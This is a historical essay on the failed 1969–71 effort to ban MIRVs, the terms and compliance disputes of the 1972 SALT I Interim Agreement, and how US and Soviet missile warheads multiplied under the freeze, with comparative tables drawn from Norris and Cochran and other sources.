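Each government's proposal left unrestricted the activity that government most needed. The United States had nearly completed its tests, so a test ban would have hindered it little, and with production unrestricted it could have built MIRVs and stored them in case the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union had flown three reentry vehicles on one missile but had no proven MIRV. Under the American terms, it would have had to stop testing before it learned how to make one, while the United States kept a finished design.

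The Soviet version would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing while the United States held back a weapon that was ready to deploy. Moscow could also have broken the ban much more easily than Washington, because American analysts could not see inside Soviet factories or nose cones, whereas an American violation could hardly have escaped the notice of Congress and the press. John McCloy, chairman of the General Advisory Committee, had made the same point about missile defences the year before, remarking that the *New York Times* would report an American ABM deployment the day after it happened.

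### The advice to drop the inspectors

The General Advisory Committee included national security insiders such as Dean Rusk, the former Air Force Secretary Harold Brown and General Lauris Norstad. In June 1970 McCloy wrote to Nixon that on-site inspection would add very little to American confidence in a MIRV ban, and that demanding it had left Washington open to the charge that its proposal was unreasonable. He warned that the talks were heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition". He also doubted that the United States could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it dropped the subject now. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service that summer, as the American tests ended.

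On 13 November the Soviet delegation restated its offer. McCloy's committee wrote to Nixon again on 1 December. The letter survives with Kissinger's reply of 24 December (Kissinger 1970). It pointed out that the United States had never proposed a MIRV test ban that did not require on-site inspection. The committee therefore wanted the American delegation to accept the Soviet ban on production and deployment and ask Moscow to extend it to flight tests, which the United States could monitor with its own instruments.

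By then there was less time, because new SS-9 tests suggested that the Soviet Union had begun a real MIRV programme, although the committee admitted that the evidence was inconclusive. The intelligence agencies judged that the new warheads might be ready within a year but would be no more accurate than the existing set of three. They might be able to destroy hardened silos by the end of 1972. McCloy and his colleagues believed that a halt before then would still be worthwhile, because even if the Soviet Union had a primitive MIRV, it could not make it accurate without test flights that the United States would see.

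The committee was most worried about Minuteman. If Soviet MIRVs put the silos at risk, the United States would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on submarines, mobile missiles, aircraft or silo defences, or rely on only two of its three forces. It could also plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which the committee thought extremely hazardous, especially if Moscow adopted the same policy. The committee was not convinced that America's own need for MIRVs outweighed the benefit of preventing Soviet ones.

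Kissinger replied that he doubted that the "rather lowkey revival" of the Soviet offer showed serious interest. He wrote that the Soviet delegates had been extremely coy when the Americans probed. He also thought that the Soviet programme had advanced and that deployment might already have started. He promised to reconsider possible MIRV limits as part of a wider review of American missiles, but no new offer followed.

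In 1971 supporters of a MIRV ban tried to get one by first banning missile defences. If both sides gave up ABMs entirely, MIRVs would be harder to justify as a way to penetrate them. Brown had suggested this order in December, and Smith took it up in January. Kissinger instead proposed to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, through their private channel, that Moscow keep its ABM system and the United States build three sites to protect missiles. Kieninger believes he did this to kill the idea of a complete ABM ban. In May McCloy again warned Nixon that simple ceilings on ICBMs and SLBMs would allow a new competition in MIRVs. In July the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out Smith about banning ABMs altogether. Smith wanted to respond at once, but Nixon was "very reluctant" to return to comprehensive agreements, and the subject lapsed.

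### Verification or preference

A ban on deployment alone was unworkable because compliance could not be verified. A test ban also raised reasonable doubts, mainly about submarine missiles and about tests that Soviet engineers might disguise by using shorter-range missiles. These doubts do less to explain why Washington never offered a test ban on its own, because Smith's agency, McCloy's committee and the agency that would have monitored the ban all thought it could be verified well enough. Smith said at the June 1969 meeting that the people responsible for monitoring had confidence in it, while those without that responsibility saw the problems.

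Military officers also worried about Soviet air defences. The Soviet Union had a very large number of anti-aircraft missiles, and with better radars some of them might shoot down reentry vehicles. If Moscow secretly improved them after a MIRV ban, American missiles with single warheads might not get through. Spiers took this seriously and wrote that about 1,000 ABM launchers, roughly the size of the full Safeguard system, were generally considered too many for the United States to give up MIRVs, because a nationwide system needs many large radars, which could also guide upgraded anti-aircraft missiles. He proposed keeping ABMs few and close together, and limiting their radars as well.

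Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) that the American conditions also included inspections of anti-aircraft missile sites, limits on upgrades and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Moscow would have had to weaken its defence against bombers, in which the United States had a large lead, to obtain a ban on a weapon it did not yet possess. When the Soviet delegation quickly agreed in April 1970 to restrict ABMs to the two capitals, the United States did not slow its MIRV programme. That is hard to explain if Soviet defences were the main reason for the programme, and Wheeler's concern with targets explains it better.

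Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead in technology and attached inspections to the April offer so that Moscow would refuse it. He has strong evidence for the first claim. Nixon had said in private that he meant to keep MIRVs, and in June 1972 Kissinger told senators that confining the competition to technology gave the United States a significant advantage.

The evidence on the inspection demand is more indirect. Krepon quotes Kissinger as writing in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". Dobrynin recalled Kissinger teasing him about the cleverness of "banning something you don't have and we already do", and believed that Kissinger knew Moscow could not accept the inspections. Dobrynin published this in 1995 and was not a neutral witness. The Joint Chiefs had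 been asking for inspectors since 1967, so the condition may also have served to keep them behind the American position. But officials knew that a refused demand could be useful. McCloy told the July 1969 meeting that an earlier study of what inspections the United States would allow on its own territory had found a good deal of reluctance, particularly in the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress. The Soviet refusal had spared Washington the decision and earned it some credit.

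*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, gives a less calculating version of this explanation. It describes Nixon and Kissinger as wanting an agreement for the sake of better relations with Moscow and caring little about its details. By Kieninger's account, Nixon did become bored during the discussion of the April options and left the choice to Kissinger. Indifference could explain why Nixon never resolved the dispute over inspections, but not why he singled out MIRVs as the subject to protect.

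The Soviet government may have made a ban impossible whatever Washington did. It had refused in 1964 to freeze forces while it was behind, and its 1970 offer would have allowed the tests it still needed. Krepon believes that hard-liners in both capitals considered MIRVs necessary and together avoided a ban. The one small hint that Moscow might have agreed came in July 1969, when Smith heard that lower-level Soviet officials were saying a MIRV test ban could come quickly, though he dismissed such reports as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". Kieninger, who argues that Washington missed an opportunity, accepts that no one knows whether Moscow would have agreed to stop where it was.

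The evidence suggests that the ban failed for different reasons at different times. In 1969 neither side had finished testing MIRVs, and American intelligence thought it could monitor a halt, but Nixon did not allow his negotiators to propose one. From the summer of 1970 a ban on testing alone would have locked in an American lead, and Soviet refusal is enough to explain its failure. A combined ban on tests, production and deployment might have been fairer to Moscow, but verification had by then become a much more serious obstacle because the United States had already put MIRVed missiles in silos. It would have had to open them to prove that it had removed the extra warheads.

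### Kissinger's regret and Krepon's reply

On 3 December 1974, after trying to cap the number of missiles with MIRVs at the Vladivostok summit, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He was referring to 1969 and 1970. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon replies that Kissinger and every other important participant had known MIRVs would bring many more warheads, vulnerable land-based missiles and a faster arms race, and had weighed and accepted these risks.

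The documents support Krepon's account of what Kissinger knew. Kissinger had heard Smith's warning in July 1969 and could restate it. On 13 July 1970, he sent Nixon a memorandum on the danger to American ICBMs once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. This is probably the July forecast listed in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Winston Lord of Kissinger's staff found the memorandum's draft bleak enough to "make one wonder why we would want to conclude a SALT agreement at all". Nixon called the memorandum very thoughtful and suggested showing it only to the statutory members of the National Security Council, if to anyone.

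Kissinger went ahead despite the forecast because the Soviet Union was deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year, Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones, and MIRVs raised the number of warheads without new silos. Laird still defended MIRVs on those grounds in 1985, as the only feasible response to the Soviet buildup. In 1987 William Hyland, who had worked for Kissinger when the decision was made, called the refusal to ban MIRVs "the key decision in the entire history of SALT I" and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a MIRV ban and tight ABM limits on the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

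In 1979 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs, and added that this would have meant preventing the Soviet Union from testing them. He had proposed to Moscow in May 1973 that it not test MIRVs, but the United States had already been deploying its own for three years, and Brezhnev turned him down.

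## The Interim Agreement of 1972: what it froze and what it left free

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the ABM Treaty. Unlike the treaty, which had no expiry date, the agreement was to last five years while negotiators worked out permanent limits on offensive weapons. The agreement has eight articles and a protocol on submarines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces them with the statements the delegations attached. Both sides accepted some of these statements, but others were unilateral, and the difference became important when the Soviet Union deployed a larger missile.

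### Silos and submarine tubes

Article I prohibited both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Each side could keep the launchers it had and finish those already under active construction, but the article did not set a number. In a 10 June letter to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) calculated that this left the United States with 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,618. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, but the freeze could work without an exact count because analysts only had to notice new excavation.

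Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for newer heavy ones. The Department of State classed the American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13 as light, and the American Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8 as older types. The only modern heavy missile was the SS-9, for which the Soviet Union had 313 silos, finished or under construction.

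Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers within these rules. According to the letter to Nixon, the agreement did not prohibit the United States from converting silos for the Minuteman III or submarine tubes for the Poseidon, the two American missiles with MIRVs. The article therefore permitted the whole American MIRV programme, and any later Soviet one, without mentioning warheads.

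Article III and the protocol covered submarines. The protocol set a baseline of 656 launch tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, counting those on nuclear-powered submarines in service or under construction. Either side could exceed its baseline only by retiring one older launcher for each additional tube, either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. Even with these replacements, the United States could have no more than 710 tubes and 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union no more than 950 tubes and 62 modern submarines.

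The American ceiling of 710 submarine tubes follows from the number of Titans. According to *The Aftermath of SALT*, the United States could exchange its 54 Titan II missiles for three more submarines. This would raise its totals from 656 tubes to 710 and from 41 submarines to 44. The Soviet Union had to retire 210 older launchers to go from 740 tubes to 950. The table below shows the totals if all of these were ICBM launchers. The last row uses data that the two governments agreed on for their next treaty and that the Federation of American Scientists also publishes.

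| | US ICBM launchers | US submarine tubes | US total | Soviet ICBM launchers | Soviet submarine tubes | Soviet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 1,618 | 740 | 2,358 |
| After every permitted exchange | 1,000 | 710 | 1,710 | 1,408 | 950 | 2,358 |
| 1 November 1978 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 1,398 | 950 | 2,348 |

The Soviet Union used its option in full, but the United States never used its own. The Soviet Union had 220 fewer ICBM launchers in 1978 than in 1972, while the exchange required a reduction of 210. The 1972 figure was an estimate that included unfinished silos, so an exact match would have been surprising.

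Some American sources give other numbers for the American ceiling. *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, the May 1972 brief from Kissinger's office, lists about 48 additional missiles for the United States, not 54, presumably because three submarines of the existing kind would carry 16 each. *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history, gives a limit of 744 tubes, apparently by mistake, since the protocol set the limit at 710 and the United States did not have enough older launchers to reach 744.

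The exchange kept the total constant while making the Soviet force more modern. The Soviet Union gave up old missiles, many of them on unprotected launchers, and gained launch tubes on hard-to-find submarines. Kissinger's office saw some benefit in this for the United States, because large missiles on unprotected launchers would probably not survive an attack and so were most useful for striking first.

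### Checking compliance

Article V made national technical means the method of verification. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites and other instruments, or deliberately conceal what the agreement limited. But neither had to change its existing practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons. A shipyard that already worked under a roof could presumably continue. Gerard Smith stressed in a separate statement that Article V applied to submarines in port or still being fitted out.

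Article VI sent questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private. The commission had held 15 sessions by September 1979, when its American head, Robert Buchheim, testified before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The published hearing, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), includes a State Department report on the disputes up to then.

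The first of these disputes began in 1973, when American analysts saw the Soviet Union digging silos of a new design at its missile bases. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study, there were about 150 of them, with doors and suspension equipment like those of missile silos. If they had been ICBM launchers, they would have violated Article I. The Soviet Union said that they were protected control posts for launching missiles from other silos, and the United States accepted this in 1977 after collecting more intelligence.

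In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling the launchers it was replacing with submarines. Of the 51 it should have finished dismantling, 41 were late. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans raised it, and agreed not to begin sea trials of more replacement submarines until they had caught up, which they did by June. The Heritage Foundation also reported 64 Soviet missile submarines at sea, two more than the limit, but the Carter administration held that the extra boats did not yet count because they had not undergone sea trials. The State Department's report records no ICBM launcher built in violation of the freeze.

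From 1973, American crews modernising and hardening Minuteman silos covered them with shelters of about 250 square metres, which the Soviet Union called concealment. The United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather, but in 1977 it reduced their size by almost half. In November 1978 Soviet negotiators added that the shelters made it harder to tell a silo with a single-warhead Minuteman II from one with a MIRVed Minuteman III. The Interim Agreement had never required that distinction, because it counted either silo as one launcher.

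### What the negotiators left free

The agreement set no limit on warheads, MIRVs, accuracy or throw-weight. It restricted missile size only through its rules on heavy launchers and silo dimensions. It also left out bombers and the weapons they carried. Kissinger's office noted that the United States would equip about 280 of its B-52 bombers to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each. Together, these bombers could carry about 5,600 missiles, more than three times the number of American launchers the agreement covered.

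The agreement left out bombers because the two governments could not agree on which aircraft to count. The Soviet Union wanted to count everything that could deliver a nuclear weapon to its territory, including American tactical aircraft in Europe, but not its own medium-range missiles facing Western Europe. The agreement also exempted diesel-powered submarines unless they received modern missiles.

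The American delegation had wanted to ban mobile ICBMs, which satellites had trouble counting. It withdrew the proposal on 20 May, six days before the signing, to conclude the agreement. Instead it stated that the United States would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union did not join this statement.

The ABM Treaty was much more thorough about defensive weapons. It allowed each side two areas, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. It also banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading them quickly, which dealt with the problem American officials had seen in Moscow's Galosh system. The two sides agreed not to develop, test or deploy an interceptor with more than one independently guided warhead, the defensive equivalent of a MIRV. They also limited the power of some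 radars, measured as the average power a radar emits multiplied by the area of its antenna.

The two governments could verify these limits only by national technical means, and no satellite could see an interceptor's warheads or the early stages of its development. So they were willing to limit the quality of weapons, and to accept imperfect verification, when it suited them both. Neither had a multiple-warhead interceptor in service to give up, whereas the United States was already deploying MIRVs on its offensive missiles.

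### The bargain

The freeze did little to limit American plans. Kissinger's office wrote in a brief that "we had no ongoing program but MIRV". The United States did not plan to build more silos, and its next missile submarine, later named Trident, would not be ready before 1978 even if work were accelerated as much as possible. The brief described the agreement as stopping part of the Soviet programme while the American one continued.

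The administration's case therefore depended on how much the Soviet Union would otherwise have built. Officials said it was adding about 200 ICBMs a year, which would mean 1,000 more over the life of the agreement. They also said it was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones in five years.

William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the SALT delegation for the Pentagon, disputed these projections before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 July (Van Cleave 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*). He pointed out that the Pentagon's recent reports had described Soviet silo construction as coming to a stop. He also calculated from the Pentagon's earlier submarine figures that the Soviet Union would have 66 to 69 modern boats after five years, not many more than the 62 it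 was allowed.

The American estimates partly support him on ICBMs. In mid-1969 the Soviet Union had between 1,274 and 1,346 launchers, including unfinished ones. By May 1972 it had about 1,618, so it had started roughly 100 a year, half the rate the administration projected. But Van Cleave also cited press reports of about 1,450 launchers in May 1971, which would mean construction had picked up again in the final year. Kissinger's office conceded that Moscow had perhaps not intended to exceed its existing numbers. The administration could not show that a large Soviet expansion was coming, though the freeze may have prevented one.

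The Soviet delegation defended its higher submarine ceiling by pointing to geography and America's allies. On 17 May Vladimir Semenov said that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 tubes. The United States had 41 of these boats with 656 tubes, which left nine boats and 144 tubes for the allies. If the allies built more, he said, the Soviet Union would have the right to do the same. He also said that the agreement only partially compensated for the imbalance, and that later talks should eliminate American submarine bases abroad. Smith rejected these arguments, and both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing.

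According to the Pentagon's history, the ceilings were unequal for a different reason. The higher Soviet limits made up for the American lead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. The history also notes that this arrangement was weak because Moscow could erase those advantages by modernising its missiles. The United States could not add launchers in return while the agreement lasted.

### The debate in Congress

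The ABM Treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution. On 15 June he told members of five congressional committees he was not asking for "blind faith", according to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011).

Critics concentrated on the launcher totals, in which the Soviet Union led by 38 percent. Kissinger's office had accurately predicted their argument that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority because the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missiles. Van Cleave thought formal approval by Congress would make this worse by advertising American weakness to other governments. He reminded the senators that in February Laird had warned of serious effects on American foreign policy if the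 Soviet Union had substantially more missile submarines.

The administration answered by pointing to the number of warheads. According to the May brief, the Minuteman III would raise the number of warheads on American ICBMs from about 1,100 to about 2,100. If the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs extensively, the United States could add nearly 1,000 more by fitting them to the rest of the Minuteman force. It could add another 1,500 to 2,000 on submarines by accepting a shorter range. Together, these steps could provide up to 3,000 more warheads without any new launchers. Kissinger's office presented this as an advantage for the next round of talks, but Smith had warned in 1969 about this kind of growth in permitted weapons.

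The answer was correct for 1972 but did not address the critics' point about the future. At the July hearing, Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington and the agreement's most influential critic, asked whether replacing the SS-9 and SS-11 with better missiles could take up virtually all of Soviet ICBM production. Van Cleave said it could. He expected the Soviet Union to put its effort into such improvements with or without an agreement, so he did not believe the freeze had halted the momentum of the Soviet programme.

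Laird and the Joint Chiefs supported the agreement on condition that Congress pay for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Van Cleave opposed the agreement but expected the Senate to approve it, and he urged the senators to attach the same condition. Many on both sides thus wanted the United States to spend more on the forces the agreement left unrestricted.

Congress approved the agreement in a joint resolution, *H.J. Res. 1227* (1972), which became law on 30 September. An amendment by Jackson asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union. The administration supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. Congress also committed itself to vigorous weapons research.

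Nixon gave Jackson unusual influence over the next talks by letting him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny. According to the Department of Defense history, when those talks opened in November the United States sought an equal total of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers for each side. This met the complaint about unequal numbers and would count bombers, but it still would not limit the warheads that the missiles and bombers carried.

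### The SS-19 and the size of a silo

The American negotiators were worried about the throw-weight of Soviet missiles and had tried to restrict this aspect of their quality. They could not measure throw-weight from a photograph, but satellites could see silos, and a silo's dimensions limit the size of the missile inside it. The two sides agreed that neither would significantly increase the dimensions of its silos when modernising them. On 26 May Smith stated that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent, and Semenov confirmed that the Soviet side understood it the same way.

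The negotiators had not settled which silo dimensions could grow. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Increasing only the depth by 15 percent adds 15 percent to the volume, while increasing only the diameter by 15 percent adds 32 percent, because 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.32. Increasing both by 15 percent adds 52 percent. Nitze said that the negotiators had not meant to allow an increase in both depth and diameter, but the agreed statement did not say so.

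The two sides also failed to define a heavy missile, although Article II depended on the term. The United States proposed a dividing line based on volume. The Heritage Foundation study of 1978 puts the line at 70 cubic metres, just above the 69 of the SS-11, the largest light missile then in service. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) gives 79 cubic metres, which may be a misprint. The Soviet delegation refused to accept a number, saying that both sides knew what the words meant. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation issued its own statement that the United States would consider any ICBM heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light one.

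In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy a MIRVed missile, the SS-19, in silos built for the SS-11. The 1978 study gives its volume as about 100 cubic metres, which would make it 45 percent larger than the SS-11. The 1979 study puts the difference at more than 60 percent. By either figure the SS-19 was a heavy missile under the American statement, and putting it in an SS-11 silo was the kind of conversion the United States had wanted Article II to prevent.

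American intelligence did not find that Soviet engineers had enlarged the silos beyond the agreed 10 to 15 percent. The engineers could still fit a much larger missile because a silo is wider than the missile it holds. In a conventional launch, the engine fires inside the silo, and the hot gas needs room to escape. Redesigning the silo can free some of this space. A cold launch, in which compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine starts, frees more. Colin Gray, a defence analyst quoted by the Heritage Foundation, estimated that a cold launch could increase the usable diameter by up to half. The SS-19 did not use a cold launch, but Gray concluded that the technique and the permitted silo growth together left no meaningful restraint on the size of light missiles.

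The U.S. government had reason to expect this, because its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had warned in 1969 that throw-weight could grow greatly even if silos stayed the same size. Even a strict reading of the 15 percent rule could not have prevented that growth.

In June 1972 Kissinger told reporters that a serious challenge to numbers on which "we have left absolutely no doubt as to our interpretation" would threaten the whole new relationship with Moscow. But the Soviet Union had not accepted the American definition of a heavy missile, and a statement by one side could not bind the other. If the SS-19 counted as a light missile, Article IV allowed the Soviet Union to put it in an SS-11 silo. The United States raised the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission in early 1975. According to the State Department's report in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations record, the missile's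 size was not a violation, and the United States raised the matter to stress the importance of the distinction between light and heavy missiles.

The Heritage Foundation accused Moscow of defying the spirit of the agreement but conceded that it had kept to the letter. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded from the SALT I record that the Soviet Union would push any advantage that a treaty's ambiguities allowed. The commission deferred the SS-19 dispute to the negotiations for the next treaty, where the two sides finally defined a heavy missile by its launch weight and throw-weight. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's glossary for that treaty listed the SS-19 as the heaviest of the existing light ICBMs.

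## How warheads multiplied under the freeze

At the end of 1969 the United States had 1,710 missile launchers, and the missiles in them carried 1,700 warheads that could go to separate targets. At the end of 1978 it had the same number of launchers and 7,264 warheads. The Soviet Union went through a similar change several years later. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1990) gives these totals in year-by-year tables. Norris and Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, and drew mainly on US government documents.

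### The American conversion

In 1978, the 1,054 American ICBM silos held 54 Titan IIs, 450 Minuteman IIs and 550 Minuteman IIIs. Each Titan II carried one warhead, as did 440 of the Minuteman IIs. The other ten Minuteman IIs carried a radio transmitter instead, to broadcast launch orders during a nuclear war. Each Minuteman III carried three warheads, so the total was 54 + 440 + 1,650, or 2,144.

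The 656 submarine tubes were spread across 41 boats, with 16 tubes each. Thirty-one boats carried 496 Poseidon missiles with ten warheads each, for a total of 4,960 warheads. The other ten boats still carried the Polaris A-3, which Norris and Cochran count as one warhead per missile, adding 160. Silos and submarines together held 7,264 warheads, or 4.25 per launcher.

The first Minuteman III went on alert at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota on 19 August 1970, and the last of the 550 was in place by 12 July 1975. The Air Force converted about 100 silos in most years, and each gained two warheads. The submarine *James Madison* made the first Poseidon patrol on 31 March 1971. Seven boats had the missile by the end of that year, 20 by the end of 1973 and all 31 in 1978. Each converted boat gained 144 warheads, so submarines supplied four-fifths of the American increase.

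The conversion was well under way when Nixon signed the Interim Agreement in May 1972. A quarter of the extra warheads were in service by the end of 1971, and 42 percent by the end of 1972, so more than half entered service under the freeze.

The least certain number in this calculation is the ten warheads on each Poseidon. Norris and Cochran (1997), in a later edition of the tables, cite testimony by Paul Nitze that suggests an average of nine until the Navy withdrew the last ten Polaris boats around 1980. With nine, the total for 1978 falls to 6,768, or about four per launcher. The Navy had also flown the missile with as many as 14 warheads. Putting 14 on every Poseidon would have added 1,984 warheads. This is presumably the basis for the 1972 estimate by Kissinger's office that submarines could carry another 1,500 to 2,000 if their missiles had a shorter range.

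### The Soviet conversion

In October 1972, five months after the signing, the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* counted 1,527 operational Soviet ICBM launchers and 516 submarine launchers. The large building programmes of the 1960s had ended, but analysts could see silos of two new designs, one small and one large. They also believed that Soviet engineers were developing two new liquid-fuelled missiles, one in the class of the SS-11 and the other at least as large as the SS-9. There were in fact three: the SS-17 and SS-19, which replaced SS-11s, and the SS-18, which replaced the SS-9.

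The table compares them with the two American missiles. The deployment figures come from Norris and Cochran, and the Soviet dates and yields come from Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), which uses the papers of the Soviet defence official Vitalii Kataev.

| Missile | Replaced | First in service | Warheads per launcher, before and after | Yield of each new warhead, megatons | Launchers at full deployment |
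|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | Older Minuteman | 1970 | 1 → 3 | 0.17 | 550 |
| Poseidon | Polaris | 1971 | 1 → 10 | 0.04–0.05 | 496 |
| SS-17 | SS-11 | 1975 | 1 → 4 | 0.4 | 150 |
| SS-19 | SS-11 | 1975 | 1 → 6 | 0.4 | 360 |
| SS-18 | SS-9 | 1974 | 1 → 8, later 10 | 0.4 and 1.0, later 0.5 | 308 |

Sources differ slightly on the date of the first Soviet MIRVs. Podvig's archival figures show ten SS-18s with eight warheads each in 1974. The American estimates behind Norris and Cochran's tables show no SS-18s with MIRVs before 1977, so they date the first Soviet MIRVs to 1975, on the SS-17 and SS-19.

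By the end of 1984 the three types filled 818 silos and carried 5,840 warheads. Another 580 older ICBMs brought the total to 6,420 warheads. Ten years earlier the Soviet Union had 1,587 ICBM launchers and the same number of warheads. Over the decade it retired 189 launchers and quadrupled its warheads. The total grew by an average of about 480 warheads a year, but much faster between 1977 and 1980, when it rose from 2,363 to 5,002.

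Norris and Cochran assume that every Soviet missile carried its maximum load, because neither they nor American intelligence knew the real one. The Soviet papers show that in 1985 the force had 278 SS-18s with ten warheads and 30 with a single 20-megaton warhead, while Norris and Cochran count ten on all 308. As a result, Podvig's total for the three missiles is about 5 percent lower than theirs. Their estimate for the mid-1980s was still good, partly because flight tests show the largest number of warheads a missile can release and the Soviets loaded most missiles close to that number.

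### Both arsenals from 1970 to 1985

| End of year | US missile launchers | US missile warheads | US bomber weapons | US total | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet missile warheads | Soviet bomber weapons | Soviet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 3,339 | 5,239 | 1,678 | 1,648 | 568 | 2,216 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 3,845 | 7,873 | 2,050 | 2,005 | 568 | 2,573 |
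| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 3,834 | 10,810 | 2,405 | 3,674 | 568 | 4,242 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 3,568 | 10,608 | 2,388 | 6,912 | 568 | 7,480 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 4,104 | 11,974 | 2,378 | 9,292 | 720 | 10,012 |

From the end of 1972 to the end of 1985, the number of American and Soviet missile launchers grew by 8 percent, from 3,760 to 4,046, while the number of missile warheads nearly tripled, from 6,033 to 17,162. Missile warheads had already increased by 77 percent by 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired. The United States accounted for most of that increase, and the Soviet Union for most of the growth after 1977.

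The figures come from the 1990 edition of Norris and Cochran's tables. They count weapons that can go to separate targets, so a missile with MRVs counts as one. They include missiles and submarines under repair but leave out spare missiles and test launchers on land. The Soviet launcher column exceeds the Interim Agreement's maximum of 2,358 because it includes tubes on old diesel submarines and on submarines the navy used for tests, many of which the agreement exempted. The launcher totals above are sums of the separate columns, because the Soviet totals printed in 1990 contain errors. These sums match the totals in an earlier edition, Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1988).

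The bomber figures are much less reliable than the missile figures. A B-52 could carry many combinations of bombs and short-range missiles, and its load depended on a secret war plan, so the tables use assumed averages. The 1988 edition gives 3,060 American bomber weapons for 1970, while the 1990 edition gives 3,339. The figures for Soviet submarines are also uncertain. The 1990 edition lists the SS-N-18 missile with seven warheads, but the 1997 edition lists it with three, which removes 896 warheads from the count for the Soviet submarine force in 1985. Other revisions in the 1997 edition nearly offset this reduction, and its Soviet total for 1985 is 9,997.

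The Pentagon published lower totals for both countries until 1981. Norris and colleagues reprint them.

| Pentagon's count of strategic warheads | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 30 September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| 1 January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Norris and his colleagues believe the Pentagon's public numbers understated bomber weapons, partly to avoid revealing war plans. The size of the American lead depends on which count is used, but in both, the American total roughly doubled in the 1970s and the Soviet total more than tripled.

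In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, defended the agreement in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. According to Kieninger, Haig wrote that the 1,710 American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The American missile force had only 4,028 warheads even at the end of that year. Haig may have included bomber weapons, since his number is close to the Pentagon's total with bombers, or he may have been counting missiles that the United States had yet to convert.

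### Why the American lead was temporary

The American lead in missile warheads was largest in 1976, when the United States had 6,832 and the Soviet Union 2,909. Kissinger had told senators in June 1972 that the lead would last for the period of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs, and he was right. At the end of 1977 the United States still had almost twice as many missile warheads, although the Soviet Union had passed it in ICBM warheads that year. By the end of 1980 the two countries had about the same number of missile warheads, and the Soviet Union moved ahead in 1981, or in 1982 if the SS-N-18 carried only three warheads. The United States kept a lead in total strategic warheads through the 1980s because of its bombers.

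Once both sides have MIRVs, a launcher limit favours the side with larger missiles, because their extra throw-weight can carry more warheads to more targets instead of one larger warhead. The CIA estimated that the single reentry vehicle on an SS-9 weighed 4.3 or 6.1 tonnes, depending on the version. Replacing an SS-9 with an SS-18 added seven warheads to a silo, and later nine. Replacing an older Minuteman with a Minuteman III added two. Even the smallest versions of the Soviet warheads were two to three times as powerful as those on the Minuteman III.

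The United States could not have closed this gap by converting more of its existing silos. With three warheads on all 1,000 Minutemen, its ICBM force would have had about 3,050 warheads, less than half the Soviet number in 1985. The agreement barred it from converting those silos for heavy missiles. The Soviet Union had far more room to grow within the rules, even in its silos for light missiles, where it could deploy the SS-19 despite American objections.

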